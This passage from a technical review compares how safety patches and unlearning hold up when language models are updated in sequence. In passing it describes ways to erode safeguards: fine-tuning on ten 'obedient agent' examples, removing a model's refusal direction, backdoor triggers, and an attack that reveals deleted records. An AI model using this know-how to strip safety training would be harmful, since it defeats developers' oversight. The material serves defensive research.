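2. Measure how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the model's internal representation of the text. If the response is weak, use an aggressive unlearning method, and if it is strong, use a gentle one.
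3. Switch off each layer in turn to see how much the loss changes, and update only the 25 percent of layers that matter most.

The test data were 600 generated texts containing personal information, imitations of copyrighted work, or harmful content such as rumors. The models had to unlearn 300 of them, one at a time. The forgetting score compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the retained texts and equals 1 if they do equally well on all the texts removed so far. The table shows this score for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, averaged over five runs.

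| Method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| O³ | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained data | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

FIT performed best over the full sequence. After 300 requests, it scored 65.6 percent on MMLU, almost the same as the 66.0 percent of the model trained only on retained texts. Plain gradient ascent scored 24.4 percent, about the same as guessing. Choosing the unlearning method to suit the request contributed most. Without this step, FIT's forgetting score after 300 requests dropped to 0.14, while without the filter for repeated text it was still 0.66.

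The score drops when a model performs either too well or too poorly on the removed texts. A value of 0.73 could mean that the model does 27 percent better or 27 percent worse than the comparison model. FIT's decline from 0.90 therefore doesn't show whether the model regained removed texts or lost too much information about them.

The last row of the table shows that later requests can reverse earlier effects. Gradient ascent with retained data had nearly destroyed the model after 60 requests, but the model had partly recovered by the 300th, presumably because every request included more training on retained texts. The recovery was welcome, but the developer has no guarantee that such training won't also restore what earlier requests removed.

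FIT's rules also depend on the order of requests. If two requests contain nearly the same text, the filter may skip the later one. FIT selects an unlearning method based on how the current model responds to the text, so an earlier removal can change which method it uses for a later one. The filter also has to keep numerical summaries of the removed texts, which may be a problem if the aim was to delete them.

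### Which studies changed the order?

None of these four studies reports a comparison between different orders of the same requests. They test how well removals and general ability hold up under one order:

- Gao and colleagues removed science topics in the order biology, physics, chemistry, economics. They repeated their experiments with three seeds.
- Wuerkaixi and colleagues used a fixed sequence for each dataset. Their mixed sequence changed which requests were next to each other, but it also changed the set of requests.
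- Belieni and colleagues gave every method the same five requests in the same order, with one seed.
- *FIT to Forget* describes its sequences as predefined. It averages five runs but doesn't say that the order varied between them.

Of the researchers discussed earlier, only Schessl changed the order of removals from a language model's own weights, and did so by subtracting engrams rather than by further training.

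The missing experiment would not take much compute. A researcher could run Belieni and colleagues' five TOFU requests in their original order and in reverse, with several seeds for each order. Scoring each request separately at the end would show which removals survived, and questions about authors the model was never asked to forget would reveal side effects.

### Forgotten or only hidden?

A model can stop giving an answer and still be close to giving it. After five TOFU requests, the 1-billion-parameter Llama's free answers about the removed facts had similar ROUGE scores with O³ (0.30) and NPO (0.32). Belieni and colleagues found a larger difference when they gave the models the correct answer up to a certain word and checked whether their top prediction for the next token was right. It was right for 84 percent of tokens with O³ and 63 percent with NPO, compared with 97 percent before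 unlearning.

*FIT to Forget* tested whether removed knowledge could return without being shown to the model again. In one set of tests, the model was trained further on retained texts, unrelated texts, or both. In another test, its weights were stored at lower precision. FIT resisted recovery best after training on both kinds of text and at lower precision, and it was competitive with other methods in the other two cases. The training tests resemble applying the next patch, which also trains the model on data unrelated to the old target. A developer could run one on a copy of the model before relying on a removal to last.

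It also helps to track probabilities as well as answers, as it did when Schessl found that erased facts had partly returned. Suppose the probability that a model refuses to give Ana's address is 0.99 after the March patch, and later patches lower it to 0.6. A test that always takes the model's most likely response will still record a refusal every time, but a user who asks repeatedly will soon get the address.

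## Do safety patches undo one another?

Many safety patches suppress behavior rather than remove knowledge. A developer might want a model to stop writing toxic text, stop assuming that nurses are women, or refuse to help with a burglary. In continual unlearning, removed facts mostly stayed removed, and the usual failure was damage to everything else. Suppressed behavior can return more easily because the model is still capable of it, so later training can restore it without teaching the model anything new.

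Very little training may be enough to undo a safety patch. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which handled every harmful request in their test safely. After ten passes through ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient agent, it handled none of them safely. After ten passes through ten refusals, it again handled about 99 percent safely. But the first ten examples came from a known attack, whereas developers don't normally design a patch to break the previous one.

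### Three patches in a row

Arif and colleagues tested what happens when the later training is itself a safety patch. Each patch is a learned prefix of 50 vectors, so the model's own weights never change and any loss must come from how the patches combine.

Each prefix starts from the vectors for a short instruction such as "Generate a safe response", which worked better than starting from random numbers. The first stage of training, imitating a safer model, keeps the text fluent but hardly reduces toxicity. The second stage applies DPO, using only pairs in which the safer model's answer is clearly safer than the unpatched model's. DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

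Arif and colleagues then patched Llama 2 7B against toxic text, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests, in that order. They combined the patches in three ways:

- Sequential: keep training the same 50 vectors on each new fault.
- Stacked: freeze the earlier prefixes and add 50 new vectors for each fault.
- Merged: train three prefixes separately and average them.

The toxic rate is the percentage of 120 prompts for which at least one of 25 answers is toxic. The bias score is the percentage of sentences that contain a gendered word. The last column gives the percentage of 77 harmful requests that the model handled safely.

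| | Toxic rate | Gendered sentences | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100 | 66 | 10 |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43 | 70 | not reported |
| Sequential | 85 | 18 | 94 |
| Stacked | 93 | 22 | 100 |
| Merged | 99 | 56 | 8 |

Sequential training made the newest patch work well but erased most of the oldest patch's effect. If all the prompts were equally risky, a toxic rate of 43 percent would mean about one toxic answer in 45, and a rate of 85 percent about one in 14. The bias patch, which by itself had cut gendered sentences to 1 percent, also weakened.

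Arif and colleagues tested only one order, so their results show how well patches are preserved when others are added, but not whether a different order would change the outcome. The results also can't show whether the toxicity patch suffered most because it came first or because toxicity is harder to suppress. The researchers didn't repeat the runs, either. In their main test of toxicity patches, apparently on the same prompts, another prefix for the same model had a toxic rate of 12.5 percent, compared with 43 percent here. Since two prefixes made for the same purpose can differ by about 30 points, the rise from 43 to 85 percent is less precise than it looks.

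Stacking preserved the toxicity patch even less well than sequential training did, although it left the patch's vectors unchanged. The model processes all the prefixes together with the user's text, so adding new vectors can change the effect of the old ones.

Of the three methods, only merging gives a result that can't depend on order, because an average is the same whichever prefix comes first. But merging barely reduced any of the faults, much as adding Ana's and Ben's separate edits missed both targets. Arif and colleagues stress that the model handled harmful requests worse with the merged patch than with no patch, but the gap between 8 and 10 percent is only one or two answers out of 77.

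Used alone, the bias patch reduced the toxic rate to zero, but Arif and colleagues warn against treating this as a real safety gain because the text became much more repetitive. For example, a bias-patched Vicuna model was given one prompt about a friend who likes gray and another about a friend who likes collecting, and it described both friends in the same words, as social, outgoing and fond of travel. A stock description like this contains no gendered words or insults, so it does well on both the bias and toxicity tests.

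### Swapping two stages of training

Training a model on a safety task and an ordinary skill can produce very different models depending on which comes first. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on one safety task and one skill, one after the other, then repeated the experiment in the reverse order. They used 2,261 examples for each task and averaged the results over three seeds.

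Their safety tasks were ToxiGen, in which the model labels statements about demographic groups as toxic or not; BBQ, questions designed to reveal stereotypes; and SaFeRDialogues, in which the model has to respond well to being told it said something unsafe. The skills were school science (ARC) and two sets of commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0). The table gives final scores for four of the nine pairings.

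| Skill and safety task | Safety score, safety last | Safety score, safety first | Skill score, safety last | Skill score, safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, BBQ | 97.7 | 54.6 | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| CommonsenseQA, BBQ | 97.8 | 51.2 | 53.4 | 71.3 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, ToxiGen | 91.0 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| ARC, SaFeRDialogues | 98.1 | 94.3 | 76.8 | 76.0 |

In all nine pairings, the safety score was higher when safety training came last, although in one the difference was less than 0.1 points. Putting safety last sometimes greatly reduced the model's skill, as in the second row. An average can also hide uneven losses. In one pairing, when commonsense training followed ToxiGen, accuracy on the worst-affected demographic group fell by 10 points more than average.

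ToxiGen and BBQ mainly test whether a model picks the right answer, and later training on a quiz with different options might disrupt that without changing how the model treats people. Of the three benchmarks, only SaFeRDialogues scores text the model writes itself, and that score never fell by more than 4.4 points. The largest order effects are therefore not direct evidence of how a model treats people.

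Ung and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature. Because the first task leaves the weights near a minimum of its loss, the first-order effect of later training almost disappears, and the next term determines how much that loss rises:

ΔL_A ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ ρ(H)‖Δ‖²

Here Δ is the change in weights during the second task, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the first task's loss, and ρ(H) is the largest curvature in any direction. The same change in weights harms the first task more when its minimum is sharper. ToxiGen and BBQ had sharper minima than the skills, but SaFeRDialogues did not. In a regression, curvature accounted for 85 percent of the variation in forgetting, but this result rests on only six tasks.

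*OrthAlign* (2025) trains for harmlessness and helpfulness, which are closer to the aims of real patches, in both orders, using a method designed to keep them from interfering. The average score was 79.6 with harmlessness first and 77.3 with helpfulness first, and the paper concludes that the method is robust to order. But each aim scored higher when it was trained last, a difference that mostly cancels out in the average. The harmless rate was 92.7 percent with harmlessness last and 88.1 percent with it first, while the helpfulness score was 61.9 and 71.1 respectively.

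*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) also reports running a model's last two training stages in both orders, with one run of each. The two resulting models differed by 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread across three seeds of a single order. The paper concludes that the models clearly differ but doesn't attribute the difference to order, because three seeds can't establish the full range of chance variation.

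None of these experiments applies the same safety patches in a different order. Running Arif and colleagues' three patches in all six orders, with several seeds for each, would show whether the order matters and whether toxicity is unusually hard to keep suppressed.

### When only the later updates change places

The order of later updates can also determine how much of an earlier patch survives. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, took two models that already had some safety training and fine-tuned them on three harmless tasks (writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions) in all six orders. The table gives the percentage of 240 harmful requests that each model fulfilled after all three tasks. Each cell contains the results for the two orders that end with the same task.

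| Last task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 43.3 and 52.1 | 76.2 and 74.6 |
| German summaries | 33.8 and 27.9 | 73.8 and 62.5 |
| Code | 19.6 and 24.6 | 57.9 and 67.1 |

The starting figures were 5.8 percent for Llama and 52.1 percent for Mistral, so every order made both models less safe. For Llama, the result depended mainly on the last task. Orders with the same last task differed by at most 9 points, while the range across all orders was 32 points. Repeating one order with three seeds gave a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 32-point range.

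When training on science questions came first, it raised Llama's rate to only 10.4 percent, but the rate averaged 47.7 percent when that training came last. A developer who tested the science update alone would have badly underestimated the damage it could do after other updates.

### What replay preserves

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared two kinds of replay, using 500 stored prompts alongside the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these prompts, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The full loss was

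L = L_task + βL_examples + αL_match

L_examples trains the model on the stored answers. L_match penalizes it for departing from the scores the original model gave to each possible next token, a technique called distillation. Setting each of α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions. The table shows results averaged over three patching orders. The harmless requests were chosen because they resemble unsafe ones.

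| | Mistral: harmful requests fulfilled | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests fulfilled | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Stored answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Distillation comes closest to preservation in the strict sense. It kept both models near their original behavior, so Mistral still fulfilled about half of the harmful requests. Training on stored answers was in effect a new safety patch. It made Mistral far safer than it had been at the start, but also made it refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. A developer who wants to preserve a recent patch by distillation has to record the scores after applying that patch, because earlier scores would train the model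 to behave as it did before the patch.

With both kinds of replay, the order of the tasks hardly affected how often the models fulfilled harmful requests. Across all six orders, the rate was between 6.2 and 8.8 percent for Mistral and between 0.8 and 2.1 percent for Llama.

Replay was much less effective in a shorter experiment by Arif and colleagues. They followed the toxicity patch with only the bias patch, and drew half of the second stage's training data from the first. The toxic rate rose from 43 to 58 percent, the same increase as without replay, though replay gave more fluent text and a lower bias score. Having too few vectors to hold both patches may be part of the reason, since toxicity prefixes longer than 50 vectors worked better on their own. It can't be the whole explanation, because stacking adds 50 new vectors for each patch and still had a toxic rate of 83 percent with replay.

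The choice of examples matters most when the developer can store only a few. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average harmfulness of its answers was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 chosen at random, and 1.19 with 150 refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the types of harm. With 1,000 examples, the two ways of choosing them gave nearly the same result. Adding too many safety examples made the model reject harmless questions.

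Ruellan and Benavides-Prado looked for a simpler test of preservation in the models' internal activity. They computed each model's refusal direction, which is the average difference in a layer's activity between harmful and harmless prompts, and measured its cosine similarity to the original direction. In Mistral, distillation left the direction almost unchanged (0.976). Training on stored answers changed it much more (0.718) but produced the safer model. Removing each model's own refusal direction while it answered eliminated 71 percent of refusals in the distilled Llama but only 6 percent in the Llama trained on stored answers. A developer therefore can't tell whether a patch still works by checking that this direction has stayed the same.

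### Why are refusals easy to lose?

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that the form of a model's refusals makes them quick to learn and just as easy to lose. Llama 3 8B Instruct began half of its answers to 1,000 harmful requests with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in only about 1 percent of answers. Zhang and colleagues call such a refusal an outlier mode because the original model was unlikely to produce it and it is almost the same for every request.

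In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence or a safe answer written for each request. The model learned to reproduce either fixed sentence almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for harmful requests it hadn't seen. The first gradients were similar in size for the refusal (58.6) and the unrelated sentence (54.4), but much smaller for the tailored answers (7.3). A small gradient here means the model needs little change to produce the answer.

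Zhang and colleagues then compared how well the two kinds of refusal last. They gave three base models safety training, then trained them on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after the second stage.

| Model | Fixed refusals, before and after | Tailored answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3, 74.8 | 28.8, 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9, 86.5 | 10.5, 70.1 |
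| Llama 3 8B | 41.9, 79.8 | 35.1, 60.6 |

All three models ended up safer with tailored answers than with fixed refusals, but mostly because they had started safer. Only in Llama did the harmful rate rise clearly less with tailored answers, and in Qwen it rose slightly more. This comparison is somewhat unfair to tailored answers, since a model that is already unsafe has less room to get worse. When the Llama models were trained further on mathematics, the share of harmful requests they refused also fell less with tailored answers (from 67.7 to 34.2 percent) than with fixed refusals (from 60.6 to 16.2 percent).

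Zheng and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call spurious forgetting. They propose that later training leaves the underlying ability in place but disrupts how the model uses it. They trained a small model on invented biographies and taught it to answer questions about them. When they started teaching it about new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps. They then retrained it briefly on questions about half of the original people, and it answered questions about the other half almost perfectly. The retraining couldn't have supplied those answers, so the model must have kept the facts.

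This argument is weaker for refusals. Zheng and colleagues restored safe behavior with ten examples, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn a stock refusal from almost no training. The ten examples may therefore have restored what the model learned in its original safety training, or they may have taught it to refuse from scratch. Giving the same ten refusals to a copy of the model that never had safety training would help show which. If the copy also reached 99 percent, the quick recovery would not be evidence that any of the original safety training had survived.

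Later patches undid most of the effect of Arif and colleagues' toxicity patch, and treating the patch as an outlier doesn't easily explain why. The patch taught the model to continue a text inoffensively, not to recite a refusal. Its answers were also more natural as measured by perplexity, the measure Zhang and colleagues recommend. Perplexity is higher for text to which a model assigns a lower probability. Measured with Llama 2 7B, it was 8.1 for the patched model's answers and 10.0 for the unpatched model's. Zhang and colleagues regard perplexity as a rough predictor of the loss of safety, not a cause. Its correlation with that loss was only 0.28 across all their models and types of refusal.

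The stacked prefixes fit the spurious-forgetting account much better because the frozen toxicity patch is still intact, and deleting the later prefixes would restore the original toxic rate of 43 percent. In the sequential version, later training overwrote the same vectors, so the patch itself may be gone.

The two explanations are compatible, because a formulaic refusal could be easy to dislodge even if the model can still recognize harmful requests. But they lead to different remedies. Zhang and colleagues would write better refusals in the first place, while Zheng and colleagues would freeze the model's lowest layers during later training. With six layers frozen, the model complied with 1.2 percent of harmful requests after training on the ten obedient-agent examples, compared with 99.8 percent when no layers were frozen. But those examples taught obedience, so freezing may have worked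 by stopping the model from learning them. The result would be more useful if the model could also learn a harmless new patch with those layers frozen.

Tests made just after a patch may not show how long it will last. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that matched in refusals, instruction following and general ability but had been trained on different text near the end of their original training. The same later update changed them differently. As with unlearning, a trial update on a copy of the patched model gives more direct evidence of whether the patch will last. If the patch fails in the trial, training on a few refusals may restore it, but that repair is another update and could weaken other patches.

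## Can order dependence be avoided by keeping patches separate or starting again?

Repairing a weakened patch means again updating weights that all the patches share. A developer can avoid this by leaving the weights alone and storing each patch separately outside the model. Alternatively, the developer can start every release from the same saved version of the model, so that no patch builds on the result of another.

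### Written rules instead of new weights

The method in *ICCU* keeps patches outside the model as written refusal rules. The developer collects removal requests for a while and then processes them together in a round:

1. Convert every example in the round's forget set into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Group the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearest cluster center and moves each center to the average of its examples, repeating until the clusters settle.
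3. Show a language model some examples from each cluster and ask it to write one rule that describes them. One such rule covers "detailed instructions for synthesizing hazardous chemical or biological agents".
4. Add the rules and cluster centers to a shared pool, then discard the forget set.

When a user asks a question, the system measures the distance from the question's embedding to the nearest cluster center. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the model answers normally. Otherwise, the system retrieves the rules of the three nearest clusters and has a language model check whether the question matches any of them. If it does, the system refuses.

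The pool is a union of sets, so it contains the same rules whichever round came first. The threshold doesn't depend on order either. For each round, the system calculates a distance that would include 95 percent of that round's examples, and it uses the largest distance calculated so far. The clustering and perhaps the wording of the rules are still partly random, but they would also vary between two runs in the same order.

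The table gives the percentage of questions refused after three rounds. The hazardous questions come from WMDP and the ordinary ones from MMLU. The simple filter directly prompts a model to judge whether a question falls within the forbidden subjects.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, simple filter | 47.0 | 59.6 | 75.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, ICCU | 96.0 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 3.3 |
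| Llama 3 8B, simple filter | 39.5 | 63.7 | 32.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, ICCU | 96.8 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 3.1 |

The system made its rules from the same hazardous questions used in this test, so its high refusal rates are partly a result of the test's design. Tests on TOFU's invented authors are more demanding. The system still refused at least 90 percent of questions about removed authors when the researchers paraphrased the questions or translated them into six languages. But in Chinese, it also wrongly refused about 30 percent of questions about other authors.

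A later rule can still interfere with an earlier one. The system retrieves only three rules per question, so a new cluster with a closer center could push out the rule that applies. To test for this, the researchers processed 20 rounds of five authors each, which produced 400 rules. The refusal rate for each earlier round varied by at most about two percentage points as the pool grew. Wrongful refusals rose from 2 to 5 percent.

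Separate patches work less well when the model has to process them all at once or when the developer averages them. The stacked prefixes weakened one another, and averaging barely reduced any fault. ICCU avoids both problems by giving the model only the few rules closest to the question.

### The same requests in different rounds

The union guarantees the same pool only if each round contains the same requests. Suppose four requests concern home addresses, phone numbers, phishing emails and fake invoices, and their embeddings lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. In each round, the developer processes two requests and writes one rule.

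| First round | Second round | Cluster centers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses, phone numbers | Phishing, invoices | 0.5 and 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Addresses, phishing | Phone numbers, invoices | 5 and 6 | 5 |

The first grouping gives one rule about private contact details and another about scams. The second gives two rules that each combine unrelated subjects. Under the first grouping, a harmless question at 5.5 is far from both centers, so the model answers it immediately. Under the second, the question is only 0.5 from a center, so it goes on to the rule check, where a vague rule might block it.

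If the developer processes requests as they arrive, the order of arrival determines which requests share a round. Order can therefore still affect the result, even though the pool is a union.

More clusters per round would help, since two rules per round would give every request in the example its own rule. *ICCU* reports that the method works well over a wide range of cluster counts, but with one embedding model, refusals of hazardous biology questions rose from 86.4 to 96.2 percent as the number of clusters increased from 1 to 9 percent of the number of examples. The paper doesn't report a test that regroups the same requests.

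Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, warn that removing a single example and rerunning k-means can change the cluster assigned to every other example. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, reduce this risk by rounding cluster centers to a grid, so that removing one example usually changes nothing. But regrouping requests can change half of a round's examples at once, and rounding is unlikely to keep the clusters the same after such a large change.

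A simpler remedy is to cluster each request on its own, even when several arrive together. Each request's rules then don't depend on the other requests in the round, though the pool will contain more rules, some nearly identical. The developer could also recluster all past requests each time, but would have to keep the forget sets that ICCU discards.

### Revoking a rule and allowing an exception

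To revoke a patch in ICCU, the developer deletes its rules. This works well if each rule belongs to one request. If a single rule covers both home addresses and phishing, deleting it removes both patches, and the developer no longer has the examples needed to write a narrower rule. The revoked patch may also have set the distance threshold, and the developer can restore the earlier threshold only if they recorded the value that each round proposed.

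Exceptions are harder to add. Suppose the March rule covers all requests for addresses, and in September the developer wants the model to give out library addresses again. The pool contains only reasons to refuse, and a single match triggers a refusal, so adding another rule can't create the exception. The developer has to either rewrite the March rule or deliberately make order matter by letting later permissions override earlier refusals.

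The rules also leave the knowledge in the model, as *ICCU* acknowledges, so anyone who can run the model without the filter can still access it. LUMoE, a method in *MLUBench* (2026), has the same problem because it leaves the original weights intact. It trains separate unlearning adapters and loads one only when a prompt requires it. Handling millions of requests this way remains an open problem.

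*FlexOlmo* (2025) instead puts knowledge in removable modules, called experts. It trains each expert on a different owner's dataset and combines them without further joint training. A developer can then switch off one owner's expert, leaving a model that never learned from that dataset. But the developer has to separate the data before training.

### Retraining as the standard

The order-independent standard for removal is a model retrained from scratch without the removed data. Let D be the training data, A the training procedure, and F₁ and F₂ two forget sets. After both removals, the target is

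A(D ∖ (F₁ ∪ F₂))

where ∖ means "without". Grouping the requests differently doesn't change this union either.

Because training is random, A can produce many models from the same data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines exact unlearning as a match between probability distributions. For an unlearning method U and forget set F, the condition is

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ S]

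for every set S of possible models. An exact method is therefore no more likely than retraining to produce any particular kind of model. If every removal meets this standard relative to the data still left, a whole series of removals gives the same distribution of models in any order.

But the training procedure must stay fixed, including the order of its stages, because Yu and colleagues showed that this order can change the result. Smaller details, such as how examples are removed, matter too. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) removed the same examples from the training of a 160-million-parameter model in three ways: by leaving blanks in their places, by shrinking the affected batches, and by repacking the remaining examples into full batches. All three versions retained the same data, but leaving blanks produced different final weights from the other two methods.

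Retraining also removes only what the deleted data alone had taught. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that other examples may reveal the same information, and behavior can persist for the same reason. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) trained image models on data in which 1 percent of the images contained a hidden trigger that caused a wrong answer. They then retrained without a tenth of the trigger images, the share a defender was assumed to have found. The trigger still worked 76 to 100 percent of the time because the remaining trigger images still taught it. A developer who wants a model to stop writing phishing emails faces a similar problem if the model could learn the skill from ordinary emails.

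### Making exact removal cheaper

*FIT to Forget* treats retraining after every request as the gold standard but describes exact methods as requiring too much computation to be practical for modern language models. SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, is the best-known attempt to reduce that computation. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. Deleting data then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also saves checkpoints as each model works through slices of its shard, so retraining can start just before the affected slice.

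With ten equal shards, one deletion affects a tenth of the data. But ten deletions at random positions affect, on average, 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 shards, so sharding avoids less retraining when many requests arrive together. Using more shards reduces the retraining for each request but, as *SoK* (2026) notes, means more models to train and maintain.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, avoid immediate retraining by turning off the adapter layers affected by a removal request. Within each shard, they train one group of layers on the first slice of data, the next group on the first two slices, and so on. If a request affects the third slice, the developer turns off the third group and all later ones. The result depends only on the earliest affected slice, so the order of requests doesn't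 matter. However, turning off those layers also discards what they learned from data that nobody asked to remove. To limit this loss, the developer trains several copies with the slices in different orders and uses whichever copy keeps the most working layers. The method covers only fine-tuning data, and the team tested it on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each client's data and add up the weight changes. To remove a client, the developer repeats that client's fine-tuning exactly and subtracts the resulting weight change, so order can't matter. The developer has to keep the client's data until the removal request arrives.

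Simple merging lowered accuracy as the number of clients grew, so Kuo and colleagues also stored a mask for each client to select the relevant weight changes. With up to 2,500 merged models, this method raised accuracy by 5 to 80 percent over simple merging and used up to 250 times less computation for unlearning than other merging methods. The base models had 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters.

A developer can also replay the original training run with the deleted examples blanked out, provided they logged the run in detail and kept a checkpoint from before the first deleted example. Abdullah X did this for a further stage of training on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and every weight matched a separate run with the same blanks. If m deleted examples lie at random positions in one pass through the data, the replay covers on average about m/(m + 1) of the run, which is half the run for one example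 and 95 percent for 20.

### Deletion by subtraction

Exact deletion is much cheaper when the model depends on its data only through sums. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a fixed recipe to turn each image into a list of numbers, φ, then fit a single layer of weights:

W = (G + λI)⁻¹B, with G = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φyᵀ

Here y marks the correct class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how strongly the fit penalizes large weights. To delete an image, the developer subtracts its terms from G and B and solves for the weights again, much as with batch-equivalent weight edits.

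Bhattacharjee and colleagues' new contribution is a way to recheck choices that a deletion might reverse. The system chooses λ by testing several values, and it also chooses labels for some images and learns from them. The method calculates how far a deletion can move each score, then rechecks only the choices whose lead could disappear. In 2,400 deletion requests on three image datasets, in several orders, the results matched full retraining every time, apart from rounding errors. The match holds even if someone chooses each deletion after seeing the previous model.

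The guarantee requires giving up accuracy or coverage. With hand-designed features, the guarantee covers every weight, but the model classified only 49 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Features from a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98 percent, but the developer can't delete anything that network learned in its own training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test any language models.

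Tavory and colleagues use stored sums in a similar way for text, images and tables, again on top of a frozen network. They build the clusters and a base predictor from a small part of the data, 0.5 percent in the main tests. Deleting an example from the rest of the data takes a subtraction, but deleting one from that small part requires a full rebuild. One version, which removes only an example's label, came within two percentage points of SISA's accuracy on 11 of 15 tasks. A second version also removes the example itself, which lowers accuracy somewhat further.

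Even an exact deletion can reveal who asked for it. An attack by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, given both the old and the new model, ranked a deleted record above one that had not been deleted 89 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

These methods all require preparation. Qiu and colleagues note that methods like SISA can't help with a model that has already finished training. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show why the trained model and the forget set may not be enough for unlearning. For example, if a learner stores only the largest number it has seen and that number is deleted, it needs the second largest, which it didn't keep. Radić and colleagues prove that, for simple learners that set a threshold, handling every possible deletion can require as much information as the entire dataset.

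### Rebuilding all patches together

A cheaper way to start again is to save the model as it was before any patches, w₀, and rebuild from it at each release. The developer pools the training examples for every current patch, shuffles them, and trains once:

w_n = Train(w₀, P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ P_n)

The result depends on which patches are in the pool, not on when the developer discovered each fault. As with retraining, the random shuffle still causes some variation. To revoke a patch, the developer leaves its examples out of the next rebuild. For the September exception, the developer replaces the March refusals about libraries with helpful answers beforehand, so the model is never trained on conflicting examples.

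If each patch needs the same amount of training and every release adds one, jointly rebuilding the model for each of ten releases takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of training, compared with 10 for sequential patching. Even 55 units is little compared with the original training of a large model. A joint rebuild also doesn't guarantee that every patch works, since one model may not have the capacity to satisfy them all.

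Some evidence suggests that joint patching does less damage than sequential patching, including Wuerkaixi and colleagues' comparison of joint and sequential removal on TOFU. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) suggests that small errors can accumulate over repeated rounds, although its method's results stayed close to those of retraining over five rounds. Neither study tested safety patches. A useful next experiment would train one of Arif and colleagues' prefixes on all three faults at once.

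As with weight edits, material prepared on the original model can become outdated once the model changes. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports tests on an image model that unlearned 5,000 training images in five sets. Altered images designed to help the model forget worked better when the researchers made new ones after each set. A joint rebuild avoids this mismatch because it always starts from the original model.

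To rebuild the model, the developer has to keep the examples for every patch. For a refusal patch, these can be requests for someone's address that don't include the address. For gradient ascent, the developer needs the forget set, which may be the data that someone asked to have erased. The saved original model still contains that information too.

| Option | Order-independent by construction? | Cost of a new patch | Can the developer revoke it? | Does the knowledge remain? |
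|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | No | One training run | Not reliably | Depends on the method |
| Rule pool | Yes, if the rounds are fixed | Writing a few rules, plus a check on every question | Yes, if its rules cover nothing else | Yes |
| Full retraining | Yes, apart from randomness | The whole original training | Yes, by retraining with the data restored | Only what the other data teach |
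| Retraining shards | Yes, apart from randomness | Retraining each affected shard | Yes, by retraining with the data restored | Only what the other data teach |
| Subtracting from stored sums | Yes, apart from rounding | A subtraction and a new solution | Yes, by adding the terms back | Possibly, in the fixed features |
| Joint rebuild | Yes, apart from randomness | Training all the patches again | Yes, at the next rebuild | Depends on the method |

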